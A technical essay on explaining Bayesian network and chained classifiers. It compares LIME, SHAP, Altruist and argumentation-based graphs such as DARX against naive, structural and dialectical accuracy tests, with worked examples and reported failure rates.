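*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) summarises LIME as sampling inputs close to the one being explained and learning a simpler model from them. Usually this model is linear, closer samples count for more in the fit, and the coefficients serve as the explanation's feature weights.

Suppose that LIME uses all sixteen inputs and multiplies an input's influence on the fit by w for each feature that differs from the explained input. With w = 1 all inputs count equally, and a smaller w means a narrower neighbourhood. Weighted least squares then gives these coefficients for e = +:

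| w | s | d | h | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −.381 | .156 | −.156 | .469 |
| 1/3 | −.390 | .038 | −.115 | .498 |
| 1/9 | −.395 | .006 | −.054 | .551 |

As w shrinks towards zero, the coefficients approach −.40, 0, 0 and .60, which are the effects of changing each feature alone. The coefficient of d is p²(.60 + .05p), where p = w/(1 + w), because d affects e only when h and n have both changed. This coefficient shrinks quickly but stays above zero for any positive w, so d fails the naive test at every width. Someone who rounds to two decimals would drop d from the list at around w = 1/50, but would still have to deal with h.

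Real implementations draw a random sample instead of using every input, which adds another source of error. A feature that the classifier never uses can correlate with the output in the sample by chance and get a small coefficient. Albini and colleagues added spurious features to trained classifiers and found that LIME attributed influence to them. An exact SHAP calculation with the formula above always gives an unused feature a value of zero, because fixing that feature never changes the average.

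### Following the model's structure

Albini and colleagues also designed variants of both methods that pass the structural test by construction. Each variant starts with a class variable that depends only on features, treats it and its direct inputs as a small classifier, and computes LIME or SHAP weights for that classifier. It then treats the class variable as a feature for the variables that depend on it, and repeats the process until it has covered every variable.

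In the toy chain, SHAP first explains c from d, h and n, and then e from s and c:

| Arrow | Weight | Effect of changing the first variable to − | Naive and dialectical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| d → c | .04 | P(c = +) stays at .60 | fails both |
| h → c | −.19 | P(c = +) rises to 1 | passes both |
| n → c | .18 | P(c = +) falls to .35 | passes both |
| s → e | −.19 | P(e = +) rises to 1 | passes both |
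| c → e | .31 | P(e = +) falls to 0 | passes both |

The false reason from h is gone, because h does affect the probability of c even though it doesn't affect e. The false reason from d remains, because SHAP still averages over the inputs of each small classifier, and d affects c in some of them.

*Shapley Flow*, which Jiaxuan Wang and colleagues proposed in 2021, also puts weights on arrows, using a causal model as the graph. It handles only one class variable. Its weight on an arrow measures how much credit flows through that arrow to the final output, whereas the weight on d → c in the table above concerns only the step from d to c.

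### How often the reasons fail

To see how common such failures are, Albini and colleagues explained 100 inputs for each of seven dataset-classifier pairs. They counted every feature with a non-zero weight as a cited reason. The table gives the average percentage of cited reasons that failed each test.

| Data and classifier | SHAP: naive | SHAP: structural | SHAP: dialectical | LIME: naive | LIME: structural | LIME: dialectical |
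|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle, naive Bayes | 0 | 0 | 16.43 | 0 | 0 | 17.14 |
| German, naive Bayes | 0 | 0 | 54.56 | 0 | 0 | 49.55 |
| California, tree-augmented naive Bayes | 0 | 0 | 16.75 | 0 | 0 | 16.75 |
| Insurance, chained Bayesian | 0 | 67.07 | 78.77 | 59.56 | 89.26 | 93.07 |
| Child, chained Bayesian | 0 | 70.97 | 75.35 | 63.74 | 89.59 | 91.16 |
| HELOC, chained tree-based | 51.77 | 100 | 94.42 | 62.21 | 100 | 97.87 |
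| LC, chained tree-based | 16.19 | 100 | 94.47 | 72.95 | 100 | 98.57 |

Naive Bayes is a Bayesian network that treats the features as independent once the class is known, and the tree-augmented version allows some dependence between them. In both, the structural description links every feature directly to the class, so no LIME or SHAP reason can fail the structural test. Most reasons fail it in the chains, because both methods link the features directly to the final answer.

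SHAP's results in the naive column differ by type of classifier, plausibly because a decision tree's output does not change until a feature crosses one of the tree's thresholds. A feature can therefore matter for other inputs but make no difference for the one being explained, like d in the toy classifier. In a Bayesian classifier, changing a feature that the model uses will nearly always change the probability at least slightly. LIME's failures on Insurance and Child, where SHAP has none, seem more likely to come from the chance weights LIME gives to unused features.

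For the four chains, the variants that follow the structure did better:

| Data | SHAP variant: naive | SHAP variant: dialectical | LIME variant: naive | LIME variant: dialectical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 0 | 41.77 | 0 | 42.56 |
| Child | 0 | 21.18 | 0 | 21.18 |
| HELOC | 25.60 | 77.88 | 31.21 | 82.09 |
| LC | 0 | 52.26 | 0 | 57.63 |

These percentages are shares of a different list of reasons. On Insurance, the rate fell from 78.77% to 41.77% because the variant replaced SHAP's false arrows with arrows between other pairs of variables, fewer of which are false, not because it corrected half of the original ones. The experiment also doesn't take the size of a weight into account, so a reason with a weight of .001 counts as much as the main one. Showing readers only the two or three largest weights might give much lower rates, or might not. In the toy example, the two largest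 SHAP weights belong to n and s, which both pass.

### Why middle values fail in naive Bayes

More than half of the reasons SHAP gives on the German credit data fail the dialectical test, but none fail the naive test. The formula for naive Bayes may explain this difference.

With two classes, each feature value multiplies the odds of a class by a *likelihood ratio*, the value's probability in that class divided by its probability in the other. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) write the model with logarithms, so each feature adds its own term. Replacing one feature's value therefore changes only that feature's ratio. A value passes as a positive reason only if its ratio is the largest among that feature's values, and as a negative reason only if its ratio is the smallest. Every value in between, like the patient's high Y, fails as either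 kind of reason.

Here is a feature with three values, where the prior odds are even and no other feature plays a part:

| Value | P(value \| class) | P(value \| other class) | Likelihood ratio | P(class \| value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .40 | .10 | 4 | .8 |
| B | .45 | .30 | 1.5 | .6 |
| C | .15 | .60 | .25 | .2 |

If the input being explained has value B, the probability of the class is .6. The mean probability over the three values is about .533, so SHAP gives B a positive weight of .067. But changing B to A raises the probability to .8, so B fails as a positive reason.

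SHAP can't make the opposite mistake here, at least if it computes the weights exactly from a fixed set of background inputs. Replacing any other value with A raises the probability for every background input, so the weight of A can't be negative. By the same argument, the weight of C can't be positive. All of SHAP's dialectical failures in a two-class naive Bayes model would then involve middle values.

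If a feature's k values were equally common, middle values would occur (k − 2)/k of the time, which is a third for three values, half for four and 60% for five. A rate of 54.56% is therefore about what we would expect from features with four or five values each. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental finding, and the real rate depends on how many values the features have and how often each occurs. The inference is consistent with the similar failure rates of LIME and SHAP in the first three rows of the table, since any method that gives a middle value a signed weight will fail.

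If the inference is right, the 54.56% is much less alarming than it looks, because "B counts towards this class" is still true compared with the average applicant.

### Averages and single changes

The false reasons in the toy example can be defended in a similar way. When h and n are both −, changing d from − to + raises P(e = +), from 0 to .60 if s is +. SHAP's weight of .026 reflects those cases. It correctly measures how much a person's expectation would rise on learning that d is +, averaged over the orders in which they might learn the four values.

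So the failure shows that we can't read the number as evidence that d made a difference to *this* output. Whether that matters depends on who is asking. A developer who wants to know which features the classifier relies on in general may be glad to see d on the list. A company that asks why the classifier predicted a problematic external event would get a false answer, even if d's weight is small.

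This defence has limits. Averaging can give an irrelevant feature some credit, but it can also cancel out the credit of a feature that matters. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a model with two features, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is 3/2 when x₂ = 1 and −1/2 when x₂ = 0. They explain the output for x₁ = x₂ = 1:

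| Order | Change when x₁ is fixed | Change when x₂ is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | from 3/4 to 1: +1/4 | from 1 to 1: 0 |
| x₂, then x₁ | from 5/4 to 1: −1/4 | from 3/4 to 5/4: +1/2 |
| SHAP weight | 0 | 1/4 |

Changing x₂ at this input has no effect, while changing x₁ moves the output from 1 to 3/2. SHAP therefore cites only x₂, which fails the naive test, and omits x₁, the only feature that would pass. The same thing can happen in a probabilistic classifier. Multiplying the outputs by .2 and adding .4 turns them into the probabilities .6, .7 and .3, and the weights become 0 for x₁ and .05 for x₂. Keeping only the largest weights would not help, because x₂ has the largest.

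### Sufficient reasons

Létoffé and colleagues judge SHAP by a definition of relevance based on what Shih and colleagues call a *prime-implicant explanation*, also known as a sufficient reason or an abductive explanation. This is a set of feature values that guarantees the classifier's decision whatever values the other features take, and that loses this guarantee if any value is removed. Under this definition, which doesn't rely on single changes, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set.

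At the all-plus input, n = + alone is sufficient for the label e = +, because it makes c = +, and then e = + whether s is + or −. Every sufficient reason includes n, so n is the only relevant feature. For a fair comparison, the table below also gives the SHAP weights for the label, coded as 1 for + and 0 for −.

| Feature | SHAP weight for the probability | SHAP weight for the label | Alone changes the probability | Alone changes the label | In a sufficient reason for the label |
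|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | −.195 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| d | .026 | .042 | no | no | no |
| h | −.051 | −.083 | no | no | no |
| n | .255 | .417 | yes | yes | yes |

The feature s never affects the label but does affect the probability, so its relevance depends on which of the two one explains. If one asks which features guarantee that the probability stays at exactly .60, the only sufficient reason is s = + together with n = +, the two features that pass the naive test.

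This agreement follows partly from logic. If changing a feature alone changes the output, no set of features that leaves it out can guarantee that output. So every feature that passes the naive test is also relevant in the sense of sufficient reasons, as long as the test and the sufficient reasons concern the same output.

The converse fails when changing a feature defeats one reason for a decision but leaves another intact. Shih and colleagues describe a classifier for university admissions with four features: work experience, first-time application, entrance exam and grades. An applicant with all four in their favour has three sufficient reasons for admission: work experience and grades together, every feature except grades, and every feature except work experience. Every feature is therefore relevant. But the classifier would still admit the applicant if any single feature were negative,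 so a test that changed one feature at a time and looked only at the decision would identify none of them as relevant.

Sufficient reasons are often too long to be useful. Shih and colleagues trained a naive Bayes model to predict a US Congress member's party from 16 votes. For one Republican, they found 30 sufficient reasons, and even the two shortest contained 9 votes each.

Izza and colleagues shorten explanations by no longer requiring certainty. They call a set of features δ-relevant if fixing those features keeps the class the same with probability greater than δ. In the toy classifier with all inputs equally likely, the label e is + for 62.5% of all inputs and for 75% of those with d = +. With δ = .7, d = + is therefore δ-relevant by itself. So d, which is irrelevant under the strict definition, becomes a complete explanation under the relaxed one, for the same reason that SHAP gives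 it a positive weight.

### The case against Shapley values

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have argued since 2023 that Shapley values are the wrong basis for explanations, and not just hard to approximate. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) demonstrates three kinds of error in *exact* Shapley values:

- an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero weight,
- an irrelevant feature gets more importance than a relevant one,
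- a relevant feature gets a weight of zero.

The toy classifier shows the first error, and the two-feature model of Létoffé and colleagues shows all three.

Much of the argument depends on what a weight means. Marques-Silva and Huang read a weight of zero as "no contribution". In the two-feature model, x₁ contributes +1/4 in one order and −1/4 in the other, so a defender of SHAP can correctly reply that its *net* contribution is zero. But people mostly use SHAP to rank features by importance, and net contribution is a poor guide to importance when contributions cancel like this.

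No other researchers seem to have published a direct reply to these examples. The critics anticipate some objections in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). One is that the examples are small and artificial, and that counterexamples should come from complex classifiers in real use. They answer that computing exact Shapley values for such classifiers is unrealistic, and that anyone who thinks the problem is limited to special cases should identify the families of classifiers without it. They also report initial experiments on publicly available classifiers in which Shapley values were misleading. Their response fairly answers the claim that Shapley values are safe in general, but it doesn't establish how often the values mislead in practice. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) acknowledges that an earlier demonstration enumerated functions exhaustively and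 didn't scale beyond a few features.

Another objection, which the critics have since adopted themselves, is that there are other ways to define Shapley values for explanations. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the errors to the characteristic function v and sets out properties that a better one must have. Létoffé and colleagues likewise keep the Shapley formula but change v so that it depends on whether a set of features guarantees the prediction. In the simplest version, v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the label e = + in the toy example, n then gets a weight of 1 and the other features get 0.

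Such a score removes the false reason from d, but its simplest version can't distinguish attacks from supports. Adding a feature to a set can never destroy a guarantee, so no weight in that version can be negative. The weights can identify relevant features, but they can't show that s = + counts *against* e = +.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) concludes that people should give up current implementations of SHAP, at least where rigour is paramount. In July 2026 Marques-Silva was still presenting SHAP's flaws, along with corrections, in an invited talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution: From SHAP to nuSHAP* (2026). *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025), which keeps a game-theoretic approach, also grants that the axioms usually cited in favour of Shapley values leave their interpretation as measures of importance ambiguous.

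### Checking the signs with Altruist

*Altruist*, a method by Ioannis Mollas, Nick Bassiliades and Grigorios Tsoumakas, helps a user decide which parts of a LIME or SHAP explanation to believe. It alters each feature and checks whether the output changes as the sign of the feature's weight would lead the user to expect. It can also help the user choose between several attribution methods by checking the explanations they produce.

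Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2022), in *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, illustrate the idea with a loan application. An applicant needs a score of 75 but gets 70. According to the explanation, her co-applicant's income of $1,000 had a little influence on the score. She applies again with her mother, who earns $1,200, as co-applicant and expects a slightly better score, but it is still 70. She concludes that the explanation was untruthful and stops trusting the system too.

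Altruist uses the results of such comparisons as the premises of arguments in classical logic. Each argument consists of a consistent, minimal set of premises and a claim that follows from them. A counterargument is an *undercut* if it contradicts the premises and a *rebuttal* if it contradicts the claim. The arguments form a tree with the initial claim at the root and counterarguments below it. An argument is defeated if at least one counterargument directly below it is undefeated, and the initial claim stands if nothing defeats it.

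In the loan case, the initial claim might be that the weight for the co-applicant's income is truthful. The objection is that the score was unchanged at $1,200, and the claim is rejected unless someone can defeat that objection. The user can follow this as a dialogue. These arguments are about the explanation, whereas the attacks and supports in a bipolar framework are meant to describe influences inside the classifier.

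The sign also means something different in Altruist. Mollas and colleagues assume that users expect a positive weight to mean that raising the feature's value raises the output and lowering it lowers the output. The dialectical test compares the current value with every other value, in whichever direction. The two can disagree in both ways. Put the values from the naive Bayes example in the order C, B, A, so that the probability of the class rises from .2 to .6 to .8:

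| Current value | Sign of the SHAP weight | Altruist's expectation | Dialectical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (lowest) | negative | fails: raising the value raises the probability | passes: every other value gives a higher probability |
| B (middle) | positive | holds in both directions | fails: A gives a higher probability |
| A (highest) | positive | holds: lowering the value lowers the probability | passes: every other value gives a lower probability |

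For the value C, SHAP's negative weight means that a low value counts against the class, which is true. Altruist rejects the weight because it treats it as a slope. Mollas and colleagues concede that SHAP doesn't assume a monotonic relation, but argue that the check is justified because users will read the weights that way anyway. Albini and colleagues therefore regard truthfulness in Altruist as agreement with users' expectations, which complements descriptive accuracy but doesn't replace it.

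Altruist is stricter than all three tests of descriptive accuracy in one respect, because it also checks weights of zero. A user would expect a weight of zero to mean that altering the feature does not change the output. In the two-feature model of Létoffé and colleagues, SHAP gives x₁ a weight of zero, but changing x₁ from 1 to 0 moves the output from 1 to 3/2. Altruist can detect this error, which the other tests miss.

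## Building an argument graph that passes the tests

Altruist checks an explanation that already exists. Albini and colleagues also propose a way to build an explanation, called a *dialectically accurate relational explanation* (DARX). It is a graph whose arrows represent attacks and supports between a classifier's variables for one input. It needs no repair because it includes only arrows that pass the tests.

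### The construction

The algorithm needs the classifier, the explained input x and the structural description.

1. Run the classifier on x. Record the winning value of each class variable and its probability.
2. Take an arrow from V to W in the structural description, and let w be the value that W has for x.
3. Replace V's value with each of its other values in turn, and record the probability of W = w each time.
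4. If every replacement lowers that probability, keep the arrow as a support. If every replacement raises it, keep the arrow as an attack. Otherwise drop it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the remaining arrows.

The graph passes the structural test because every arrow in it came from the structural description. It passes the dialectical test because step 4 *is* the dialectical test. It then passes the naive test as well, as long as every variable has at least two values. (A variable with only one value has no replacements, so by the letter of the definition its arrow would be both a support and an attack.)

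An empty graph would also pass all three tests, but a DARX contains every arrow that can pass. Any other signed graph that passes the structural and dialectical tests for the same input is therefore part of the DARX. The definition even keeps arrows unrelated to the class variable being explained. In the toy chain, a DARX for c would include the arrow from s to e, so anyone drawing the graph for a reader will want to remove such arrows.

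The algorithm guarantees only that the graph passes the tests, and the tests can miss a misleading arrow. In the earlier Bayesian network with a third class variable a, for example, the algorithm would keep the misleading support arrow from c to e.

The structural description is often easy to get. For a chain of classifiers, an analyst only needs to know which variables each classifier takes as inputs, and the classifiers can remain black boxes. For a Bayesian network classifier, Albini and colleagues use each class variable's *Markov boundary*, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others uninformative about it. For a single black box, the only available arrows run directly from the features to the class, so the DARX is a flat list of reasons for and against.

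The running time is at most proportional to t · Σ|Ω(V)|, where t is the time for one prediction and the sum counts the possible values of all the variables. This bound doesn't depend on the number of arrows because one run of the classifier returns the probabilities of all its class variables, so replacing V's value once tests every arrow that leaves V. The toy chain has six variables with two values each, so the bound is twelve predictions, but it needs only six, one for the original input and one for each of the five variables that have an outgoing arrow. With twenty two-valued features and one class variable, the algorithm needs 21 predictions, although there are over a million possible inputs.

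### Running it on the chain

The table shows the algorithm's work for two inputs. In both, s and d are + and the classifier predicts c = + and e = +, each with probability .60. Each probability in the table is the probability that an arrow's target is + after its source has changed.

| Arrow | All features +: after the change | Decision | h and n both −: after the change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
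| d → c | .60 | drop | .35 | support |
| h → c | 1 | attack | .35 | support |
| n → c | .35 | support | 1 | attack |
| s → e | 1 | attack | 1 | attack |
| c → e | 0 | support | 0 | support |

At the all-plus input, the DARX has the same arrows and signs as the SHAP variant that follows the chain's structure, except that it omits the false support from d. The other input gives a different graph, in which d is a reason and h and n have switched roles. The switch is a smaller change than it looks, because a sign in a DARX belongs to a variable's *current value*. In the first graph, a healthy housing market counts against a drop in consumer confidence, and in the second, an unhealthy one counts towards it.

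The graph has no numbers on its arrows, so the support from n to c, which is .25, looks the same as the support from c to e, which is .60. An analyst could label the arrows with these values, since the algorithm has already computed them.

### True arrows, false paths

In the first graph, as in the earlier example, h attacks c and c supports e, so a reader may wrongly conclude that h counts against e.

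This reading has a basis in argumentation theory. In bipolar argumentation, an attack on something that supports an argument counts as an *indirect attack* on that argument. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives this definition and lets a set of arguments attack another argument indirectly as well as directly. *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (2025) identifies indirect attacks in the same way in a graph about a loan application. Under these definitions, h would be an attacker of e in the DARX.

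The original probabilities are enough to check each path from a feature through c to e. To do so, change the feature, run the whole chain and look at e:

| Input | Feature | Its arrow to c | What the path suggests | P(e = +) after changing the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features + | h | attack | h counts against e | .60, no change |
| All features + | n | support | n counts towards e | 0 |
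| h and n both − | d | support | d counts towards e | 0 |
| h and n both − | h | support | h counts towards e | 0 |
| h and n both − | n | attack | n counts against e | .60, no change |

Neither attack on c reaches e, because the chain passes on only the winning value of c. If a feature attacks c = +, changing that feature makes c = + more probable, so + wins by a larger margin and the second classifier gets the same input. Whenever an intermediate variable has two values and passes on only the winner, changing a single attacker can't affect anything further along through that variable.

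A variable can also support c without affecting e. When s, d and n are + and h is −, c = + has probability 1. Changing n lowers this to .60, so n supports c, but + is still the most probable value of c and P(e = +) stays at .60.

When an intermediate class variable has three values, a path can even have the wrong sign. Suppose their probabilities are .40, .35 and .25, and changing one feature makes them .45, .55 and 0. The feature attacks the first value, which is the most probable, because the change raises its probability from .40 to .45. But after the change, the second value is the most probable. If the first value supported e, the probability of e now falls, so the feature was a reason *for* e, although the path suggests it was a reason against e.

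The paths would be accurate if the chain passed on c's whole probability instead of the winner. P(e = +) would then be the average of its values for c = + and c = −, weighted by the probability of each. For a feature that reaches e only through c, the change in P(e = +) would equal

[change in P(c = +)] × [P(e = +) if c is + − P(e = +) if c is −].

The signs in this formula multiply as a reader of the graph would expect. At the all-plus input, P(e = +) would be .36, and changing h would raise it by .40 × .60 = .24, to .60, so h really would count against e = + in that classifier.

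So an accurate graph of a chain needs a further check if readers will follow its paths. The check takes almost no extra computation, because when the algorithm replaces h to test its arrow to c, the same prediction includes the new probability of e. If that probability hasn't changed, an analyst explaining e could leave out h, or keep it and note that its influence stops at c. If a feature can reach e by several routes, the check only establishes the total effect. Testing a single route requires holding the variables on the other routes fixed.

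### Influence-driven explanations

The same four researchers had used the DARX arrow test three years earlier, in *Influence-Driven Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Rago, Albini and colleagues, 2020). They wanted explanations to include the intermediate variables that LIME and SHAP skip. Their method starts from *influences*, which are the network's arrows reversed. In a naive Bayes network, the arrows run from the class to the features because the network stores the probability of each feature value given the class. Influences run from the features to the class because the classifier predicts the class from the features.

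They then choose an *explanation kit*, a list of relation types, each with a true-or-false condition called a relation property. An influence enters the graph under a given type if it meets that type's condition for the input being explained. The graph may contain only variables with a path to the variable being explained. The later definition of DARX no longer includes this restriction. The *monotonic* kit has two types, attack and support, whose conditions are given in step 4 of the algorithm above.

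Their running example predicts whether to play outside. Temperature and pressure determine whether the classifier predicts rain, and rain, temperature and wind determine whether it predicts playing outside. The input is low wind, medium temperature and low pressure, and the classifier predicts rain and no playing outside. The paper's conditional probabilities, which it gives to two decimals, yield these values for rain:

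| Temperature | Pressure | P(rain) |
|---|---|---|
| medium | low | .975 |
| low | low | .975 |
| high | low | .999 |
| medium | high | .209 |

Low pressure supports rain, because the only alternative pressure value lowers the probability of rain from .975 to .209. Medium temperature has no arrow to rain, because a high temperature would make rain slightly more probable but a low temperature would make no difference. Rain supports the decision not to play outside, and low wind and medium temperature attack that decision.

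Rago, Albini and colleagues think the monotonic condition matches what people expect from a reason, but they recognise that it can leave a graph sparse or empty. Their *stochastic* kit relaxes the condition by comparing the answer's probability under a value with its average probability under the variable's other values, weighted by how common they are. The value is a support if it makes the answer more probable than that average, and an attack if it makes the answer less probable. In the example, the probability of rain averages .987 over low and high temperature, so medium temperature now attacks rain.

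The stochastic kit also handles the middle value B in the earlier naive Bayes example, where the class had probability .8 for A, .6 for B and .2 for C. The average over A and C, weighted by their frequencies of .25 and .375, is .44. B's .6 is higher, so B is a support, whereas a DARX would drop it. The stochastic arrow means "more probable than with a typical other value", which is often what people mean by a reason, but it no longer shows what any *particular* change would do. When every variable has two values, the two kits produce the same graph.

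A third kit uses winning values instead of probabilities. An influence is *critical* if changing the source to any other value, while the target's other inputs stay fixed, changes the target's winning value. In the play-outside example, pressure is critical for rain, and rain is critical for playing outside. If the pressure were high, the classifier would predict no rain and therefore predict playing outside.

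Critical influences largely solve the problem with paths, because each step guarantees the change that the next step depends on. In the toy chain at the all-plus input, the critical arrows are n → c and c → e, which form the one path from c's inputs to e that the earlier check confirmed. The computation required for the full counterfactual kit grows exponentially with the number of values, and the researchers couldn't run it on all their datasets. But most of that computation presumably goes into finding *potential* influences, which matter only in combination with other changes. A check for critical arrows alone can reuse the predictions that the DARX algorithm makes.

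The paper claims to prove that every critical influence is also a monotonic support. This is true when the target has two values, but with three the proof fails because a value can lose its lead while becoming more probable, as when probabilities of .40, .35 and .25 change to .45, .55 and 0. An analyst marking the critical supports in a DARX should therefore test for them separately when class variables have more than two values.

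### What the evaluation of influence-driven explanations found

Rago, Albini and colleagues tested their kits on nine datasets, six with naive Bayes classifiers and three with chains. The monotonic kit satisfies its own condition by definition, so the experiments could only show the drawbacks of doing so and how the other kits compare.

Building a monotonic graph takes little computing time. For the Child network, a medical example with 7 observed variables and 13 class variables, it took less time than 60 predictions, while LIME with its default settings takes as long as 5,000. At 40 milliseconds per prediction, the slowest time recorded for any classifier tested, that would be under 2.4 seconds for the graph and 200 seconds for LIME. The method involves no sampling, so the same input always gets the same graph.

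The stochastic kit violated the monotonic condition in 0% to 18.5% of the sampled cases, depending on the dataset. According to the paper's text, it had significantly fewer violations than LIME and SHAP on every naive Bayes classifier, but in the paper's figures LIME had slightly fewer on the classifier for a parole dataset (13.2% against 13.3%).

These percentages probably understate how many arrows fail. On the German credit data, the stochastic kit turned all influences into arrows, while the monotonic kit turned only 51.6% of them into arrows. Every monotonic arrow is also a stochastic one, so 48.4% of the stochastic arrows must fail the monotonic condition, yet the reported violation rate is 18.5%. The two figures are consistent if the evaluation picked one replacement value at a time and counted how often the probability moved the wrong way. An arrow from a feature with ten values can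 fail because of two of them and still hold in most such trials. Nearly half the arrows have some exception, but a randomly chosen change will usually move the probability in the direction the arrow suggests.

None of these experiments involved people, so the claim that readers expect monotonic reasons remained an assumption until Albini and colleagues ran a user study for DARX.

### Drawing arrows from a property of argumentation

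*Explaining Causal Models with Argumentation* (Rago, Baroni and Toni, 2022) takes its rule for drawing arrows more directly from argumentation theory. Leila Amgoud and Jonathan Ben-Naim had studied *bi-variate reinforcement*, a property of methods that compute the strength of arguments. Roughly, strengthening an attacker should never strengthen its target, and strengthening a supporter should never weaken its target.

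Normally, someone draws a graph of attacks and supports, a method computes the strengths, and a theorist checks whether the method has the property. Rago, Baroni and Toni instead start with the values that a model computes for its variables, treat them as strengths, and draw whichever arrows make the property hold. They call a rule for drawing arrows this way an explanation mould.

Their models are causal models, in which an equation determines each internal variable from its direct causes. The values of each variable need an order, such as 0 < 1 or low < high. An arrow from V to W is a support for the explained input if

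- no value of V above the current one would lower W,
- no value of V below the current one would raise W, and
- at least one change of V would change W, in the direction that a support implies.

For an attack, the directions are the other way round.

The paper illustrates this with a group deciding whether to enter a pizzeria. They enter if it seems genuinely Italian, which it does if both "margherita" is spelled correctly on the menu and there is no pineapple on the pizzas. With correct spelling and no pineapple, spelling supports "Italian", pineapple attacks it, and "Italian" supports entering. If there is pineapple, spelling no longer supports "Italian", because the place would not seem Italian however the word was spelled.

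This rule differs from the DARX rule in what a sign means. Here, a sign describes what *more* of the variable would do, so pineapple is an attacker even though there is none on the pizzas. A DARX for the same situation would make the *absence* of pineapple a support. Both are correct, but somebody who learned to read one kind of graph would misread the other. Altruist's check and the dialectical test differ in the same way.

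The reinforcement rule handles middle values better. In the earlier example, a DARX drops the arrow from the patient's high Y because a very high Y would raise the risk further. Under the reinforcement rule, that arrow is a support for the risk, since raising Y raises the risk and lowering Y lowers it. However, the rule can't handle unordered values such as occupations, and it rejects a variable whose high and low values are both dangerous when the current value lies in between. A DARX can keep the arrow from such a variable because the current value is safer than every alternative.

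The two methods also change intermediate variables differently. Rago, Baroni and Toni *intervene*, replacing the variable's equation with a fixed value and leaving its causes alone. Albini and colleagues condition on the new value, which is why the arrow from c to e has the wrong sign in the network with a. Intervening would correctly make c an attacker there.

Rago, Baroni and Toni evaluate this method only mathematically. They prove that each model and input has only one such graph for a given choice of variables, that the graph has no cycles, that no arrow is both an attack and a support, and that every arrow follows a direct causal link. For models whose variables are all 0 or 1, they also prove that changing the source of any arrow changes its target. They leave user studies and computing time to later work.

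They point out that, in the pizzeria graph, a user can see at once that they can change the decision by changing whether the place seems Italian, through either the spelling or the pineapple. That works because each of these has only one route to the decision, but it doesn't work for every model of this kind. Let y be a copy of x, and let z be 1 exactly when x and y differ. If x is 1, then y is 1 and z is 0. Changing x changes y, so x supports y. Forcing y to 0 changes z to 1, so y attacks z. But changing x leaves z at 0, because y changes along with it. The graph then has a path from x through y to z and no direct arrow from x to z, so it doesn't show the reader that x makes no difference to z.

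### How much argumentation contributes

These graphs are accurate because each arrow is tested against the model. The proofs for DARX would still hold if "attack" and "support" were replaced with "lowers" and "raises". The proofs use no *semantics*, the part of an argumentation framework that determines which arguments are accepted or how strong they are.

Rago, Albini and colleagues also define explanation kits for LIME and SHAP, in which the condition for drawing an arrow is the sign of the feature's weight. These kits differ only in that condition and still produce graphs of attacks and supports, but the graphs can fail the monotonic test. One of LIME's graphs contains an arrow from wind to rain, although wind has no influence on rain in that classifier.

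The filter also works without a DARX. An analyst could take the SHAP variant that follows the chain's structure and delete every arrow that fails the dialectical test. At the all-plus input, this removes d → c and leaves the same arrows as the DARX, with SHAP's weights.

Standard semantics can contradict an accurate graph. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) computes *semi-stable extensions* because every finite framework has at least one and because they lead to explanations that cover many features. A semi-stable extension is a set of arguments that don't attack each other, counter every attack on the set, and leave as few arguments as possible undecided. In the toy DARX for the all-plus input, h attacks c and s attacks e, while nothing attacks h or s. If we consider only these attacks, the single semi-stable extension contains s, d, h and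 n and rejects both c and e, although the classifier predicted + for both.

The reason is that "attack" has a weaker meaning in a DARX. A healthy housing market makes a drop in consumer confidence less probable without preventing it, whereas in these semantics an argument is rejected if nothing counters an attack on it. The graphs of Rago, Baroni and Toni avoid this conflict when all variables are 0 or 1, because the target of an attacker with the value 1 always has the value 0. Rago, Baroni and Toni prove that variables with the value 1 never attack one another, either directly or through the usual forms of indirect attack. This result connects the graphs to argumentation theory, but it depends on leaving out every influence that is too weak to change its target's value.

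Argumentation contributed the requirement itself, the dialectical test, which resembles monotonicity properties that theorists had proposed for methods of computing argument strength. Albini and colleagues say they aimed to use argumentation to define what explanations should satisfy, rather than the explanations themselves. They present DARX as a proof that the requirement can be met, not as an advance in explaining Bayesian networks. Someone could have arrived at the same test from causal reasoning, by asking what happens to the output when one thing changes. Argumentation supplied a reason to insist on a consistent direction for every alternative value, and a format in which c can be both a conclusion and a reason.

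Later work has applied the requirement to other models. In *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (2025), two agents take turns contributing arguments about how to classify an image. When an agent learns an argument from the other, it labels the argument as an attacker or a supporter according to how the argument changes the agent's own evaluation, and the size of that change becomes the argument's strength. The paper proves that the resulting explanations are monotonic. As with DARX, the proof works because the effect determines the label.

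## Checking what the graph leaves out

An explanation with no arrows passes all three accuracy tests. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) call an explanation *correct* if every effect it shows is real, and *complete* if it shows every real effect. In *On the Tradeoff Between Correctness and Completeness in Argumentative Explainable AI*, they use the empty graph to argue that correctness alone can be trivial. They were responding to the reinforcement rule of Rago, Baroni and Toni, but the argument applies equally to a DARX.

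Some omissions are deliberate. Albini and colleagues allow an explanation to keep only the k most important features, and most readers would rather have a few reasons than a long list. But a reader may take a missing arrow to mean that the variable makes no difference, when it was left out for some other reason.

### Graphs of the whole model

Potyka and colleagues begin with a graph that describes a classifier for all inputs at once. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the graph has one argument per feature and one per class. Let r be any assignment of values to the features other than X. Then

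- X attacks the class if P(class | X = 0, r) > P(class | X = 1, r) for every r,
- X supports the class if P(class | X = 0, r) < P(class | X = 1, r) for every r.

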